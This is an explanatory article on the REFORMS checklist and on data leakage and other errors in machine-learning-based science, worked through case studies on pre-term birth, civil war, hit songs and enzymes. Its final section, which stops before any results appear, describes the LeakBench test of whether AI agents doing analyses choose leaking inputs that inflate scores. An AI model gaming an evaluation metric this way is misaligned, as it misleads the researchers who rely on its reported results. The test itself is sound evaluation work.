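# The REFORMS checklist for valid machine-learning-based science

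## What goes wrong when scientists use machine learning as evidence?

*REFORMS* is a checklist of 32 questions for scientific studies that use a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a claim. Nineteen researchers, led by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, published it in *Science Advances* in May 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier collected evidence that scientists in many unrelated fields were making the same mistakes with such models, and that these usually made the models look better than they were.

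A machine-learning model is a program that learns from many examples a rule connecting inputs, such as a patient's age and test results, with an outcome, such as whether the patient fell ill. In machine-learning-based science, researchers use the rule's success as the evidence for a scientific claim. A political scientist may argue that civil wars are predictable because a model predicts them. A medical researcher may argue that electrical signals from the uterus carry information about early birth because a model can use them to identify women who will deliver early. Such claims lose their support if the model's performance was measured incorrectly.

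The preprint of *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes science that uses machine learning from research on machine-learning methods and from commercial prediction. Methods research aims to improve general-purpose techniques, and its whole result is often a higher score on a standard dataset. Commercial prediction has a narrower aim. For example, a social media company that predicts who will click on an advertisement needs the predictions to hold only on its own platform, mostly wants to know which of several models is best, and soon finds out whether the predictions were right. A scientist usually makes a claim about a wider group of people or cases, called the target population, and may not be able to check it so quickly.

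Researchers usually test a model on new data, because a flexible enough model can memorize the examples it learned from and score perfectly on them while being useless on any others. They divide their data into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which they measure its performance. The test score is a fair estimate of how the model would do in the target population only if the test cases are really new to the model, contain nothing that would be unavailable in real use, and resemble the cases the claim is about.

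Those conditions are harder to meet in science than elsewhere, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) explain in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. In a prediction contest, an independent organiser builds the dataset and hides the test set until the end. Most scientists have all the data while they build the model, and no one else ensures that they keep the test set out of the process.

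### Data leakage and its eight types

Data leakage is a spurious link between a model's inputs and the outcome, created by how researchers collected, sampled, processed or modelled the data. The link does not exist in the target population, so leakage usually inflates measured performance. In their newsletter, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan compare leakage to teaching to the test. Their taxonomy has eight types of leakage in three groups.

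Four types of leakage come from poor separation of training and test data. The crudest is having no test set. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patient outcomes, 45 of which reported only how well the model fitted the data used to build it. Researchers may also process all the data together before splitting it, for instance when they fill in missing values. They may use all the data to choose which input variables to keep, so that the choice already reflects what works on the test set. Finally, duplicate records may end up in both the training and test sets, which happens easily when researchers merge two collections that share a source.

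The second group has only one type, the illegitimate input. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient was taking drugs for it. The American health technology company Epic made a similar mistake in a model it released to hospitals nationwide to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One input was whether the patient had a prescription for antibiotics, which doctors typically give after diagnosing sepsis. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide this group further because judging whether an input is legitimate requires knowledge of the subject.

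In the third group, the test set does not represent the target population. Three types belong here:

- Temporal leakage: the model learns from data later than the events it is supposed to forecast.
- Dependence between training and test cases: in one study of tissue images, pictures of the same patient appeared in both sets, although the claim was about new patients.
- Sampling bias: a study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so tested its model on an easier population than the one it made claims about.

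Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage, though earlier writers did not. They include it because it has the same cause as other leakage, a spurious correlation, and the same effect. Leakage of this kind therefore depends on the claim as well as the data. A pneumonia model tested at one hospital doesn't have this problem if the researchers claim only that it works there.

### How copying patients produces a near-perfect score

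In an invented example, a researcher has data on 100 patients, of whom 10 have a condition (positive) and 90 do not (negative). Many models do badly when one class is so rare, so the researcher over-samples, copying each positive patient's row until it appears nine times. The table now has 90 positive and 90 negative rows. The researcher then randomly assigns 80% of the rows to the training set and 20% to the test set. A positive row in the test set is new to the model only if the same patient's other eight rows are all in the test set too. The chance of that is about 0.2 to the eighth power, or roughly 1 in 400,000.

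So almost every positive row in the test set has an exact copy in the training set. If no two patients have the same data, a worthless rule that answers "positive" when a row also appears in the training set and "negative" otherwise would score almost perfectly. On new patients, it would always answer "negative". Splitting the 100 patients first and copying positives only within the training set prevents this.

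This problem has occurred in research on pre-term birth. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) reviewed 24 machine-learning studies that used a public database of 300 recordings of the uterus's electrical activity, 38 of them from pregnancies that ended in pre-term birth. They judged 21 of the studies to be flawed. Eleven had over-sampled before splitting the data into training and test sets. Eight had tested on an unexplained subset of the recordings, and two had cut recordings into segments, so pieces of one recording may have ended up in both sets. Kapoor and colleagues later overstated this finding by writing that all 21 had made the over-sampling error.

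The 11 studies mostly used methods that generate artificial patients resembling the real ones, which has much the same effect as making exact copies. To show this, Vandewiele and colleagues generated 10,000 cases of pure noise and labelled a random tenth of them positive. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.95 when they over-sampled before the split and 0.48 when they over-sampled after it.

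They then rebuilt the 11 studies, filling in missing details as favourably as they could, and came close to the published scores only when they made the error on purpose. One study had reported an AUC of 0.99, but the same method reached only 0.54 with the steps in the right order. Across all 11 methods, the corrected values ran from 0.47 to 0.62. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) examines the same literature using only the published numbers, and includes a case where the reported scores could not have come from the stated test procedure on the original data.

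### How many papers, and how much inflation?

Pre-term birth was one of the cases Kapoor and Narayanan collected. They gathered reviews in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields, and added up the affected papers. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gives a total of 329 papers in 17 fields, from 20 reviews. The version published in the journal Patterns in 2023 gives 294 papers in 17 fields, from 22 reviews. The project page, which has the same title as the preprint, lists 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews, in a table last updated in May 2024.

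The drop in affected papers from 329 to 294 seems to come from a recount. The preprint lists 62 affected papers from a review of COVID-19 imaging and 30 from a review of computer security, while the project page lists 16 and 22. The later rise to 648 is partly due to the addition of a review of legal research, which supplied 156 of the papers.

These totals don't show how common the errors are, because they come from reviews that had already found something wrong, not from a representative sample of machine-learning-based studies. Fields use different words for the same errors, so a systematic search was not feasible, and Kapoor and Narayanan present their figure as a lower bound. Most of the reviewers had also read only the papers and not the code, which may contain further errors. Some reviews give a rate for the papers they examined (48 of 71 in one review of clinical epidemiology), but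 others discuss a single faulty study.

Counting papers also doesn't measure how much the errors matter. Two experiments from 2026 examined this by running a faulty and a correct version of the same analysis side by side. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used 2,047 datasets. Doing preparatory steps, such as putting all variables on a common scale, on the full data instead of the training set changed the AUC by no more than about 0.005. Choosing among models by their test scores added 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random starting points added 0.045. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) found a similar ordering on eight datasets. The effect was about 0.02 for steps that used the test set's outcomes, 0.015 for duplicated cases, and roughly zero for scaling or for filling in missing values with medians.

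This complicates a simple reading of the survey, since scaling all the data together is a standard example of leakage, and Kapoor and colleagues use it themselves. Some of the affected papers may have results that are only slightly wrong. But both experiments used ordinary tabular data and report averages. Sharma copied only a fifth of the test cases into the training set, whereas in the pre-term studies nearly every positive case had closely related cases in the training set, and the inflation exceeded 0.4 in several of those studies. Leakage seems to do the most damage in small datasets with a rare outcome and a weak signal, as in the prediction of civil war.

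### The civil-war studies

Several political scientists had reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), far outperformed logistic regression, a statistical method used in their field for decades. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for work on the subject from January 2016 to May 2021 and found 124 papers. Fifteen of them focused on predicting civil war and tested a model on separate data, and 12 of those 15 came with complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan examined these 12 and re-ran the analysis wherever they found an error. Four papers had errors, and they were the only ones of the 12 that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals.

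The paper by Muchlinski and colleagues is the most striking example. More than 95% of the values in its test set were missing, which the paper did not mention, and 70 of the 90 variables had no test-set values at all. The researchers filled the gaps using the training and test data together, with the outcome (war or peace) as one of the inputs, so the filled-in values contained information about the outcome that the models were supposed to predict. Sharma's harmless gap-filling ignored the outcome, and only a fifth of the values were missing. After correction, the random forest's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.64, slightly below the 0.68 of the best logistic regression.

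Two later papers reused data in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in the missing values. In one of them, by Wang, the best complex model scored 0.94 and the best logistic regression scored 0.80. After correction, the scores were 0.82 and 0.81. The fourth paper's inputs included proxies for the outcome, such as the number of civil wars in progress. Its best models were 99.0% accurate. Without the proxies, the best complex model was 97.4% accurate, slightly below the 97.5% achieved by a rule that repeats the previous year's outcome.

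The corrected results also have weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that no method of filling in missing values can produce a good test set when 95% of the values are missing, and they could not check the three papers that lacked complete code and data. Their re-analysis undermines the published evidence that complex models are better at this task, but complex models might still outperform simpler ones if better data become available.

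Another problem, besides leakage, was that nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty. Blair and Sambanis, for example, reported an AUC of 0.85 for a new model, but their test data contained only 11 onsets of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC. The four baseline models had nearly the same intervals, and the new model was not significantly better than any of them.

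### Why "crisis", and what a failure means

Kapoor and Narayanan speak of a reproducibility crisis for two reasons. First, the failures are systemic, since nearly every field that had looked for them systematically had found them, often in a majority of the papers reviewed. Second, there was no systemic remedy, so each field was rediscovering the same errors on its own. The survey is evidence that the failures recur across fields, but it does not establish what share of all such research is faulty. Kapoor and Narayanan repeated the warning in a 2025 Nature article, *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science*, arguing that AI could do science more harm than good without clear protocols to catch errors.

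Kapoor and Narayanan use "reproducible" more broadly than usual, requiring that the analysis also be correct. They judge what counts as an error mainly by the consensus in machine-learning textbooks. Many researchers instead mean computational reproducibility, which is getting the same results again from the original data and code. An analysis with a bug meets that standard as long as the bug produces the same wrong number each time.

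According to the project page, a failure in this sense means that the evidence falls short of the accepted standard, or that the claim holds in narrower circumstances than asserted. It does not prove the claim false. Uterine signals may still help predict early birth, but the 11 studies gave no good reason to think so. The project's researchers also don't see a failure as a sign of carelessness. Narayanan has had several failures in his own applied work and expects more.

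### The model info sheet

The first remedy Kapoor and Narayanan proposed was the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions about leakage. Researchers who fill it in have to argue that the test set played no part in building the model, that every input is legitimate, and that the test data come from the population the claim is about. Researchers could use the form to find their own mistakes, and journals could require it to give reviewers specific statements to challenge. The form matters because, as the two note in their preprint, nobody could have caught the four civil-war errors by reading the papers.

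They tried the form on those four papers and concluded that it would have exposed every error, but they already knew where the errors were. The exercise shows that the form contains the right questions, but an author who doesn't realise that filling gaps in the full dataset is a mistake may still answer them wrongly.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their 21-question form on leakage has limits. Nobody can verify the answers without the data, the code and the computing environment, and a wrong answer may give reviewers false assurance. Subtle leakage may still get through in fields where neither authors nor reviewers know much about machine learning. The form also covers only leakage, although ten of the 22 reviews in their survey had reported poor data, five a lack of computational reproducibility, and four a badly chosen performance measure. A study with 11 war onsets and no confidence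 interval could have met the form's requirements on all 21 questions. REFORMS covers these wider problems too, and only one of its eight parts is about leakage.

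## What does the checklist ask, and why?

REFORMS grew out of an online workshop that Kapoor, Narayanan and three students held on 28 July 2022. More than 1,700 people registered, according to Rouse, who wrote about the event for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Narayanan had told the other organisers he would count 30 participants as a success. The programme lists 15 of the 19 people who later wrote REFORMS as organisers, speakers or panellists (Princeton University, 2022).

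The group drafted the checklist around the steps of a typical modelling study. To check that they had missed nothing important, they consulted three existing checklists: the one used by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference; TRIPOD, for prediction models in health research; and CLAIM, for AI in medical imaging. None suited science in general. The NeurIPS list, for instance, has no question about the population a claim concerns. The 19 authors discussed the draft in a virtual meeting, edited it together, flagged unclear items independently and removed items that would apply to only a few kinds of study. The meeting also led them to write guidelines for every item. They wanted a list simple enough for wide adoption that would still catch as many common mistakes as possible, according to *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it* (Lyon, 2024). The items therefore rest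 on a literature review and the agreement of 19 people, most of them from one workshop. The group did not test experimentally which items prevent errors.

Kapoor and colleagues called the August 2023 preprint "Reporting Standards for Machine Learning Based Science". They gave the 2024 journal version the subtitle "Consensus-based Recommendations", and in its abstract they offer recommendations for "conducting and reporting" such research. The new wording is milder, since recommendations aren't binding, but it also covers how researchers do a study as well as how they write it up. Both versions have 32 questions.

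### Three goals and eight modules

In *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, their launch post on AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan separate errors of execution from errors of interpretation. An error of execution, such as leakage, makes the model's score wrong. In an error of interpretation, the score may be right, but the researchers oversell it, for example by claiming that a model is suitable for clinical use after testing it only under narrow conditions.

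The checklist has three goals. The first is to tie the model's performance to the scientific claim, which guards against errors of interpretation. The second is to make sure that researchers measure the performance correctly, which guards against errors of execution. The third is to give independent researchers what they need to find either kind of error. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, in *REFORMS checklist template*, arrange the items in eight modules, shortened here:

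| Module | Items |
|---|---|
| 1. Study goals | 1a target population; 1b reason for choosing it; 1c reason for using machine learning |
| 2. Computational reproducibility | 2a dataset; 2b code; 2c computing infrastructure; 2d instructions; 2e script that reproduces all results |
| 3. Data quality | 3a sources; 3b sampling frame; 3c why the data suit the task; 3d outcome variable; 3e sample size; 3f missing data; 3g why the sampling frame represents the target population |
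| 4. Data preprocessing | 4a excluded cases; 4b impossible or corrupt cases; 4c all transformations of the data |
| 5. Modelling | 5a description of all models; 5b reason for the model types; 5c evaluation method; 5d how the authors selected the reported model; 5e tuning of settings; 5f appropriate baselines |
| 6. Data leakage | 6a separation of training and test data; 6b dependencies and duplicates; 6c legitimacy of each input |
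| 7. Metrics and uncertainty | 7a performance measures; 7b uncertainty estimates; 7c statistical tests |
| 8. Generalisability and limitations | 8a evidence of external validity; 8b where the findings should not hold |

### From the claim to the data

Authors begin by naming the target population (1a), as specifically as "US children aged between 12 and 18". Researchers often leave this vague. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review by Lundberg and colleagues, which found that none of the quantitative papers published in a top sociology journal in 2018 described in enough detail the quantity it set out to estimate. Authors also explain why they chose the population, which may simply be that data on it existed, and why they used machine learning. A traditional statistical study might estimate how income relates to depression, while a machine-learning study might measure how accurately anyone can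 predict depression from all the available data. Readers need to know which of these the authors are trying to do.

Item 1a matters most in combination with 3b and 3g. In 3b, authors describe the sampling frame, which is the list or set they drew their data from, and in 3g they argue that it represents the population in 1a. Suppose a team makes a claim about all adults with diabetes but took its data from one university hospital, where the cases are unusually severe. Adding more patients from the same hospital would only narrow the confidence interval around a misleading number, making the team more confident in it. The team could reweight its sample to match the wider population or restrict the claim. Kapoor and colleagues accept unrepresentative data for some purposes, such as comparing groups within the sample.

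The other items on data quality deal with simpler omissions. In 3d, authors define exactly what outcome the model predicts, because it is often a stand-in for what researchers care about, as when they use grade averages to measure academic performance. In 3e, they report the number of distinct individuals as well as the number of rows, because 10,000 rows may come from only 5,000 patients. In 3f, they report how much data is missing. A truthful answer to 3f would have drawn attention to the gaps in Muchlinski and colleagues' civil-war data.

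Module 2, which comes before the data in the checklist, is meant to let someone else re-run the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had offered to share their data on request, and 93% did not share it. Even with the authors' help, Liu and Salganik spent 13 months trying to reproduce the 12 papers in a special journal issue they edited on predicting children's life outcomes, and succeeded with seven. The checklist therefore has separate items for the exact version of the data and code, the computing environment, written instructions and a script that runs everything. Authors who cannot release private records can publish an artificial dataset that imitates those records.

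Module 4 covers what researchers did to the data before modelling. Leaving out cases can change the answer to the research question. For example, Hofman and colleagues showed that how well a model predicts the spread of social media posts depends heavily on how popular a post must be to enter the dataset. In item 4c, researchers list every transformation in order. Under the guidelines, they also separate steps that depend on other cases, such as replacing a missing value with the average, from steps that do not, such as taking a logarithm. To avoid leakage, researchers must split the data before carrying out the steps that depend on other cases, and then do those steps within each part.

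### Building and testing the model

Researchers usually try several types of model and many settings, then report the best. In item 5d, they explain how they chose it. If they chose by test score, the winning score is too high even when every other step was correct. For example, if 20 models guess at random on 100 yes-or-no test cases, each will score about 50% on average, but the best will typically score about 59%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing on a third portion of the data and using the test set once, at the end. Those with little data can use nested cross-validation, which repeats the split many times and keeps the choice of model inside each training portion. Kapoor and colleagues cite a critique by Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, who found another error of this kind in the civil-war study by Muchlinski and colleagues, which had used the same cross-validation both to choose the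 model and to evaluate it.

Item 5f addresses a less visible kind of unfairness by requiring authors to justify that they tuned the baselines properly. If a team spends weeks adjusting its new model but runs the older method once with default settings, the new model will probably win, partly because of the extra effort. The guidelines exempt comparisons with human performance from this item, although those can be unfair too.

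The three items of module 6 cover seven of the eight types of leakage. Under 6a, authors show that every step of processing and modelling used only training data. An honest answer reveals whether they had no test set, processed the data before splitting it, or used all the data to choose input variables. Under 6b, they describe how they handled duplicates and related cases, such as several scans of one patient. This item also covers temporal leakage, which can arise from randomly splitting data collected over time. Under 6c, they explain why each input, or each group of similar inputs, would be legitimately available in real use. The eighth type, sampling bias, comes up under 3g and, when researchers have removed cases themselves, under 4a. The researchers who left borderline cases out of their autism study would have had to explain why under 4a.

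In module 7, authors justify their choice of performance measure, since accuracy can look excellent when one outcome is rare. They also give an uncertainty estimate for every score (7b). One common method is the bootstrap, in which researchers repeatedly draw random samples from the test cases, with replacement, and see how much the score varies. Kapoor and colleagues consider such estimates more useful than significance tests alone, partly because many comparisons have no known valid test. If Blair and Sambanis had followed 7b, readers would have seen how little evidence 11 onsets of war could provide.

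### Where the finding should hold

The two items in Module 8 determine how much a reader may conclude from a correct score. Authors give evidence of external validity in 8a, either by testing on data from elsewhere or by arguing from earlier research that other settings are similar enough.

The evidence a study needs depends on its claim. One team found that the typical sender of US campaign emails in the 2020 election cycle used sensationalist clickbait in 37% of its emails. This claim is about a pattern, so the natural check is whether other election cycles look similar. Another team built a model to forecast influenza in a city, so it matters whether that particular model keeps working in later years. A third team developed an algorithm for assigning refugees to places where they are likely to find work. Its claim was about the approach rather than one trained model, so a test elsewhere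 could involve training a new model on local data.

In item 8b, authors name situations in which they do not expect the finding to hold. They usually know these better than readers do, and a specific statement makes it harder for others to exaggerate the result. A model may also perform worse over time as technology, populations or behaviour change.

### The hit-song study

*Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak, 2023) reported that a model could classify songs as hits or flops with 97% accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan used the study as their main example when they launched the checklist.

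In the experiment, 33 people wore heart sensors while listening to 24 recent songs. A streaming service had chosen the songs and classed 13 as hits, with more than 700,000 streams each, and 11 as flops. A commercial platform converted the heart data into an "immersion" score, meant to capture attention and emotion. The researchers averaged this score across listeners and calculated "retreat", a measure of the least immersive moments. The models therefore had 24 cases to learn from, with two numbers for each.

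Logistic regression identified 69% of hits and 62% of flops. Merritt and colleagues considered 24 songs too few for machine learning, so they generated 10,000 synthetic songs with nearly the same averages and correlations as the real ones. They trained a combination of models on half of these and tested it on the other half, where it was right 97.2% of the time.

But both halves came from the same 24 songs, with more than 400 synthetic songs for each real one, so a synthetic song in the test half was likely to closely resemble some in the training half. Nearly all the weight in the combined model went to k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by finding the most similar training cases (here, three). This method does very well when the training data contain near-copies of the test cases. Merritt and colleagues also tested the model on the 24 real songs, and it classified 23 correctly,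 but the training data had been generated from those same songs.

This is the same over-sampling error as in the pre-term birth studies, on a larger scale. When researchers at Princeton University corrected it using the original data, accuracy was little better than random guessing. They also found that a model could reach 100% accuracy on the synthetic songs.

Several items would have exposed the problem. Under 3e the researchers would have reported 24 distinct songs next to 10,000 rows. Under 4c they would have listed the generation of synthetic songs before the split, and under 6a they would have had to argue that this step used only training data, which was untrue. Item 2b would have made it obvious that they had published their data but not their code. A description of the inputs under 5a would have made clear that the "neural" measures came from heart sensors. The Princeton researchers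 counted 70 uses of "neural" or "brain" in the paper and five of "heart" or "cardiac". The methods section already showed that the synthetic data was generated before the split, though, and the paper still passed peer review.

A correct test on 24 songs could still establish very little. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.7 and n = 24, this is about 9 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 52% to 88%. That interval includes 54%, the accuracy of calling every song a hit. If the 5,000 synthetic test songs were independent, the standard error of the 97.2% accuracy would be only about 0.2 points. Item 7b therefore helps only if researchers calculate uncertainty from the number of real songs. The Princeton correction has the same imprecision, so although it removes the evidence for the 97% claim, it does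 not prove that heart data contain no information about hits.

The sample also differed from the population of interest, a problem that item 3g covers. Merritt and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 4% of new songs become hits, but more than half of the songs in their sample were hits. If 4% of songs are hits, a rule that always predicts a flop is 96% accurate. Even if the model's published success rates (96.6% for hits and 97.6% for flops) held for new releases, more than a third of the songs it predicted to be hits would be flops.

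Merritt and colleagues state some of these limits at the end of their discussion: their sample was relatively small, the synthetic data may have given too much weight to subtle relationships, and they had no outside songs to validate the model on, which "might have overfitted the data". This covers part of what authors should report under module 8, but the abstract presents the 97% without any such warning. They also argue that their large effect sizes make similar accuracy on other songs likely, and Zak told PsyPost (*Scientists use AI and unconscious brain activity to identify hit songs*) that he was confident the results would replicate.

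Other weaknesses are harder to catch with REFORMS. Scientific American's *Can Your Body’s Response to Music Predict Hit Songs?* quotes Stefan Koelsch, a neuroscientist at the University of Bergen, who thinks the immersion measure needs more validation. The study does not explain how the platform calculates immersion. Zak co-founded the company that runs the platform, and the paper lists the company as one of his affiliations but declares no conflict of interest. REFORMS has no item on financial interests. Kapoor and colleagues intend the checklist to supplement a field's existing requirements.

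### Filling in the form

For each item, authors give the page or section where they report the information, or explain why they have left it out. They can attach the completed form to the paper as an appendix. Kapoor and colleagues do not require strict adherence and let authors and referees decide which items are relevant. For example, authors may be unable to provide a script that reproduces every result if the analysis ran on a university computing cluster or used private data.

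REFORMS also comes with a completed sample, Princeton University's *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*. It covers a 2019 *Science* paper by Obermeyer and colleagues on racial bias in an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted medical costs, and the paper examined how this choice of outcome affected Black patients. The REFORMS team filled in the form from the published paper and its supplements.

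Some of the answers for the study by Obermeyer and colleagues are strong. The researchers reported how many patients and patient-years they counted, kept each patient entirely in either the training or the test set, and published artificial data in place of private records. For external validity, the algorithm's manufacturer had repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result.

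Eight of the 32 items are marked "Not reported", including those on missing data, excluded cases, data transformations and the settings where the findings should not hold. For most of these, the form includes an invented example of a good answer. These gaps prevent a reader from checking the work, but they don't show that the researchers did anything wrong.

The answer to item 6a is less complete than it looks. According to the form, the model used only the previous year's data to predict each year, and no patient appears in both the training and test sets. This doesn't show whether the researchers filled in missing values or rescaled variables before splitting the data, which is a central part of the item. Readers couldn't tell from the paper either, because the transformations aren't reported under 4c.

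## Does filling in the checklist make results more reliable?

For REFORMS to make science more reliable, researchers have to use it, using it has to improve what they report, and better reporting has to lead to fewer wrong results. Evidence from other checklists gives some support to the idea that using one improves reporting, but it is much harder to show that better reporting leads to fewer wrong results.

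### Who uses it

Kapoor and colleagues hoped that authors would use the checklist from the planning stage onwards, that referees with doubts about a paper would ask for a completed form, and that journals would require it. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, lists it among more than 500 checklists, but a listing doesn't show that any journal requires the form or that authors fill it in. The REFORMS team filled in the sample for the study of racial bias themselves, so that isn't evidence of use either.

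El Emam, Leung and colleagues (2024) announced in *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)* that all JMIR Publications journals had officially adopted CREMLS, a 37-item checklist for medical prediction models. The journals recommend the checklist but don't require it, so official adoption doesn't guarantee that authors fill it in. The journals do require completed checklists for randomised trials and systematic reviews, but they chose to assess the benefits and the burden on authors before deciding whether to do the same for machine learning.

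### Do checklists improve reporting?

The most encouraging figures come from the NeurIPS conference. Pineau and colleagues, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, report that about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results. In 2019 the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended but did not require sharing these materials, and the proportion rose to over 75%.

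This comparison can't show how much of the rise the checklist caused. Researchers may have become more willing to share code anyway, and the 2019 papers came from a different mix of authors. To isolate the effect, the organisers would have had to give the checklist to a random half of the authors and compare the two groups.

Computer security conferences tried a different measure, committees that evaluate papers' code and other materials, but it seems to have made little difference. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, cite a review of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences. Only 40% of the papers came with such materials, and only 44% of those materials ran successfully. The committees brought no statistically significant improvement in how many authors provided materials or how well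 the materials worked. The NeurIPS figure counts papers that came with code and data, which is a lower standard than code that runs.

El Emam and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which reminding peer reviewers of the items in reporting guidelines did not make published articles more complete. They also cite studies in which papers that followed guidelines more closely received more citations and more favourable editorial decisions, but careful researchers might achieve both without a checklist.

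*Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer* (Smiley, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues, 2025) scored 45 studies, the latest 15 each on diagnosis, treatment and prognosis, against CREMLS and TRIPOD+AI, an updated version of TRIPOD. Of these studies, 98% lacked a sample-size calculation, 69% did not mention known problems with the data, and 93% gave no details of access to their code. None explained how the researchers had handled outliers. The audit shows that omissions are common, but it gives little evidence about the effect of checklists because it did not compare authors who had used one with authors who had not.

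Smiley and colleagues also rated 89% of the same studies as having a low risk of bias, so many of the omissions may have been harmless. But a low rating means only that the raters found no problem in the published article. Without code, they could hardly have detected a mistake like the over-sampling in the pre-term birth studies.

Checking the code takes a lot of work. During their 13 months of work on the special issue, Liu and Salganik exchanged dozens of emails with authors, and even installing the right version of every software package was difficult. They could not reproduce five of the 12 papers, and published those five with the code and data as they were. Few journals could do this much for every paper.

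### Does better reporting make findings more valid?

A researcher can fully report a step that was done wrongly. One CREMLS item covers how authors dealt with a rare outcome, and El Emam and colleagues illustrate it with a paper that reports using SMOTE, a method that generates artificial cases. The pre-term birth researchers who generated artificial patients before splitting their data could have completed this item truthfully. Item 6a of REFORMS does cover the order of the steps but, like the model info sheet, it depends on authors knowing why the order matters.

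Keita and Homan, who mention REFORMS by name, point out that someone who has invented results can fill it in as easily as any other form. They accept that such forms help honest researchers avoid mistakes, which is the checklist's purpose. "We want to keep honest people honest," Narayanan told Lyon. In surveys that Keita and Homan cite, about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once, while up to 34% admitted to other questionable practices. People probably under-report both, but judging by these figures, a tool with no effect on fabricators could still be useful.

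Keita and Homan want conferences to require a tamper-evident record showing that a particular computation produced the numbers in a paper, and have built a system to create one. The system doesn't examine the data, so it would certify an analysis with data leakage as readily as a sound one. For example, the inflated scores in the civil-war papers came from real computations.

Another objection is that reproducible code can rest on bad data. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop gives an example from outside machine learning in *Trust in data* (Bishop, 2026). A 2020 study examined whether research funded by the US National Institutes of Health used newer ideas than other research. The study treated words and phrases as ideas and dated each by its first appearance in the scientific literature. Its data and code were public. Bishop found that one article's eight words and phrases were counted as 22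 separate contributions because some belonged to several categories. The article was about sexual partnerships among African-American crack smokers, but the terms "African-American" and "crack" were not in the database. Anyone who re-ran the code would have reproduced these oddities.

The data in Bishop's example would have been awkward to defend under module 3 of REFORMS, which covers data quality. But authors write this defence themselves, and someone who knows the subject still has to judge it.

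### The enzyme paper

Reviewers may not have that knowledge, as a widely read paper on enzymes illustrates. *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, published in Nature Communications, presented a model trained to predict which chemical reaction a protein helps to carry out. The model made predictions for 464 poorly understood proteins in the bacterium *E. coli*, and laboratory tests confirmed three of the predictions. According to *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (Thomas, 2026), the paper seemed sound on its own terms, with separate training, validation and test sets.

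The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied one of these proteins for more than a decade and had already disproved the model's prediction in the laboratory. She and her colleagues then checked 453 of the predictions individually against databases and earlier research. They published the results as *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

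For 121 proteins, the public protein database UniProt already listed the same reaction code that the model predicted. For another 15, it described the same function without a complete code. These 136 predictions were correct but not new (Thomas counts 135). About 105 of the 121 were already in the version of UniProt that supplied the training data, so the model had been trained on those answers.

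Other errors were unrelated to leakage. Thomas notes that the model predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not produce, and gave 12 different proteins the same narrow function. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues conclude that current models mostly fail to make new predictions of this kind and that they make basic logical errors that human annotators avoid.

REFORMS might not have caught these problems. Its leakage items concern overlap between training and test data, but here the training data overlapped with the proteins presented as discoveries, which could have happened even with a clean test set. Recognising the mycothiol error took knowledge of the bacterium. Kapoor and colleagues say that no single document can teach newcomers everything they need, and that the checklist may be less useful than direct verification when results are easy to check. Here, three laboratory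 tests were too few to verify hundreds of predictions.

In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how specialists also caught the errors in a claim about new materials. In December 2023, two papers in Nature reported that AI had discovered more than 2.2 million new materials and that a robotic laboratory had made 41. Critics found that most of the 41 had been misidentified and that the rest were already known.

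Specialists have little incentive to do this work. Thomas (2025) reports in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* that the enzyme paper had 22,000 views and ranked in the top 5% of research for online attention. De Crécy-Lagard contacted its authors and the journal, and her team's rebuttal was rejected several times before another journal accepted it. A checklist could be part of the protocols that Narayanan and Kapoor call for in *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science*, but only if someone competent has the time and a reason to check the answers.

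### When AI agents do the analysis

AI agents, which write and run code with little supervision, now carry out analyses like these. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents introduce leakage. The main task was to predict, at admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. The available inputs included three that hospitals record only after admission, such as the length of the stay.

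Bao and colleagues first ran a simple program, without a language model, that repeatedly added whichever input most improved the AUC on validation data. It chose all three leaking inputs in all ten runs, so the objective itself rewards leakage. They then gave language-model agents the same task on synthetic patient records, with different instructions. The table shows how many runs out of ten used a leaking input.

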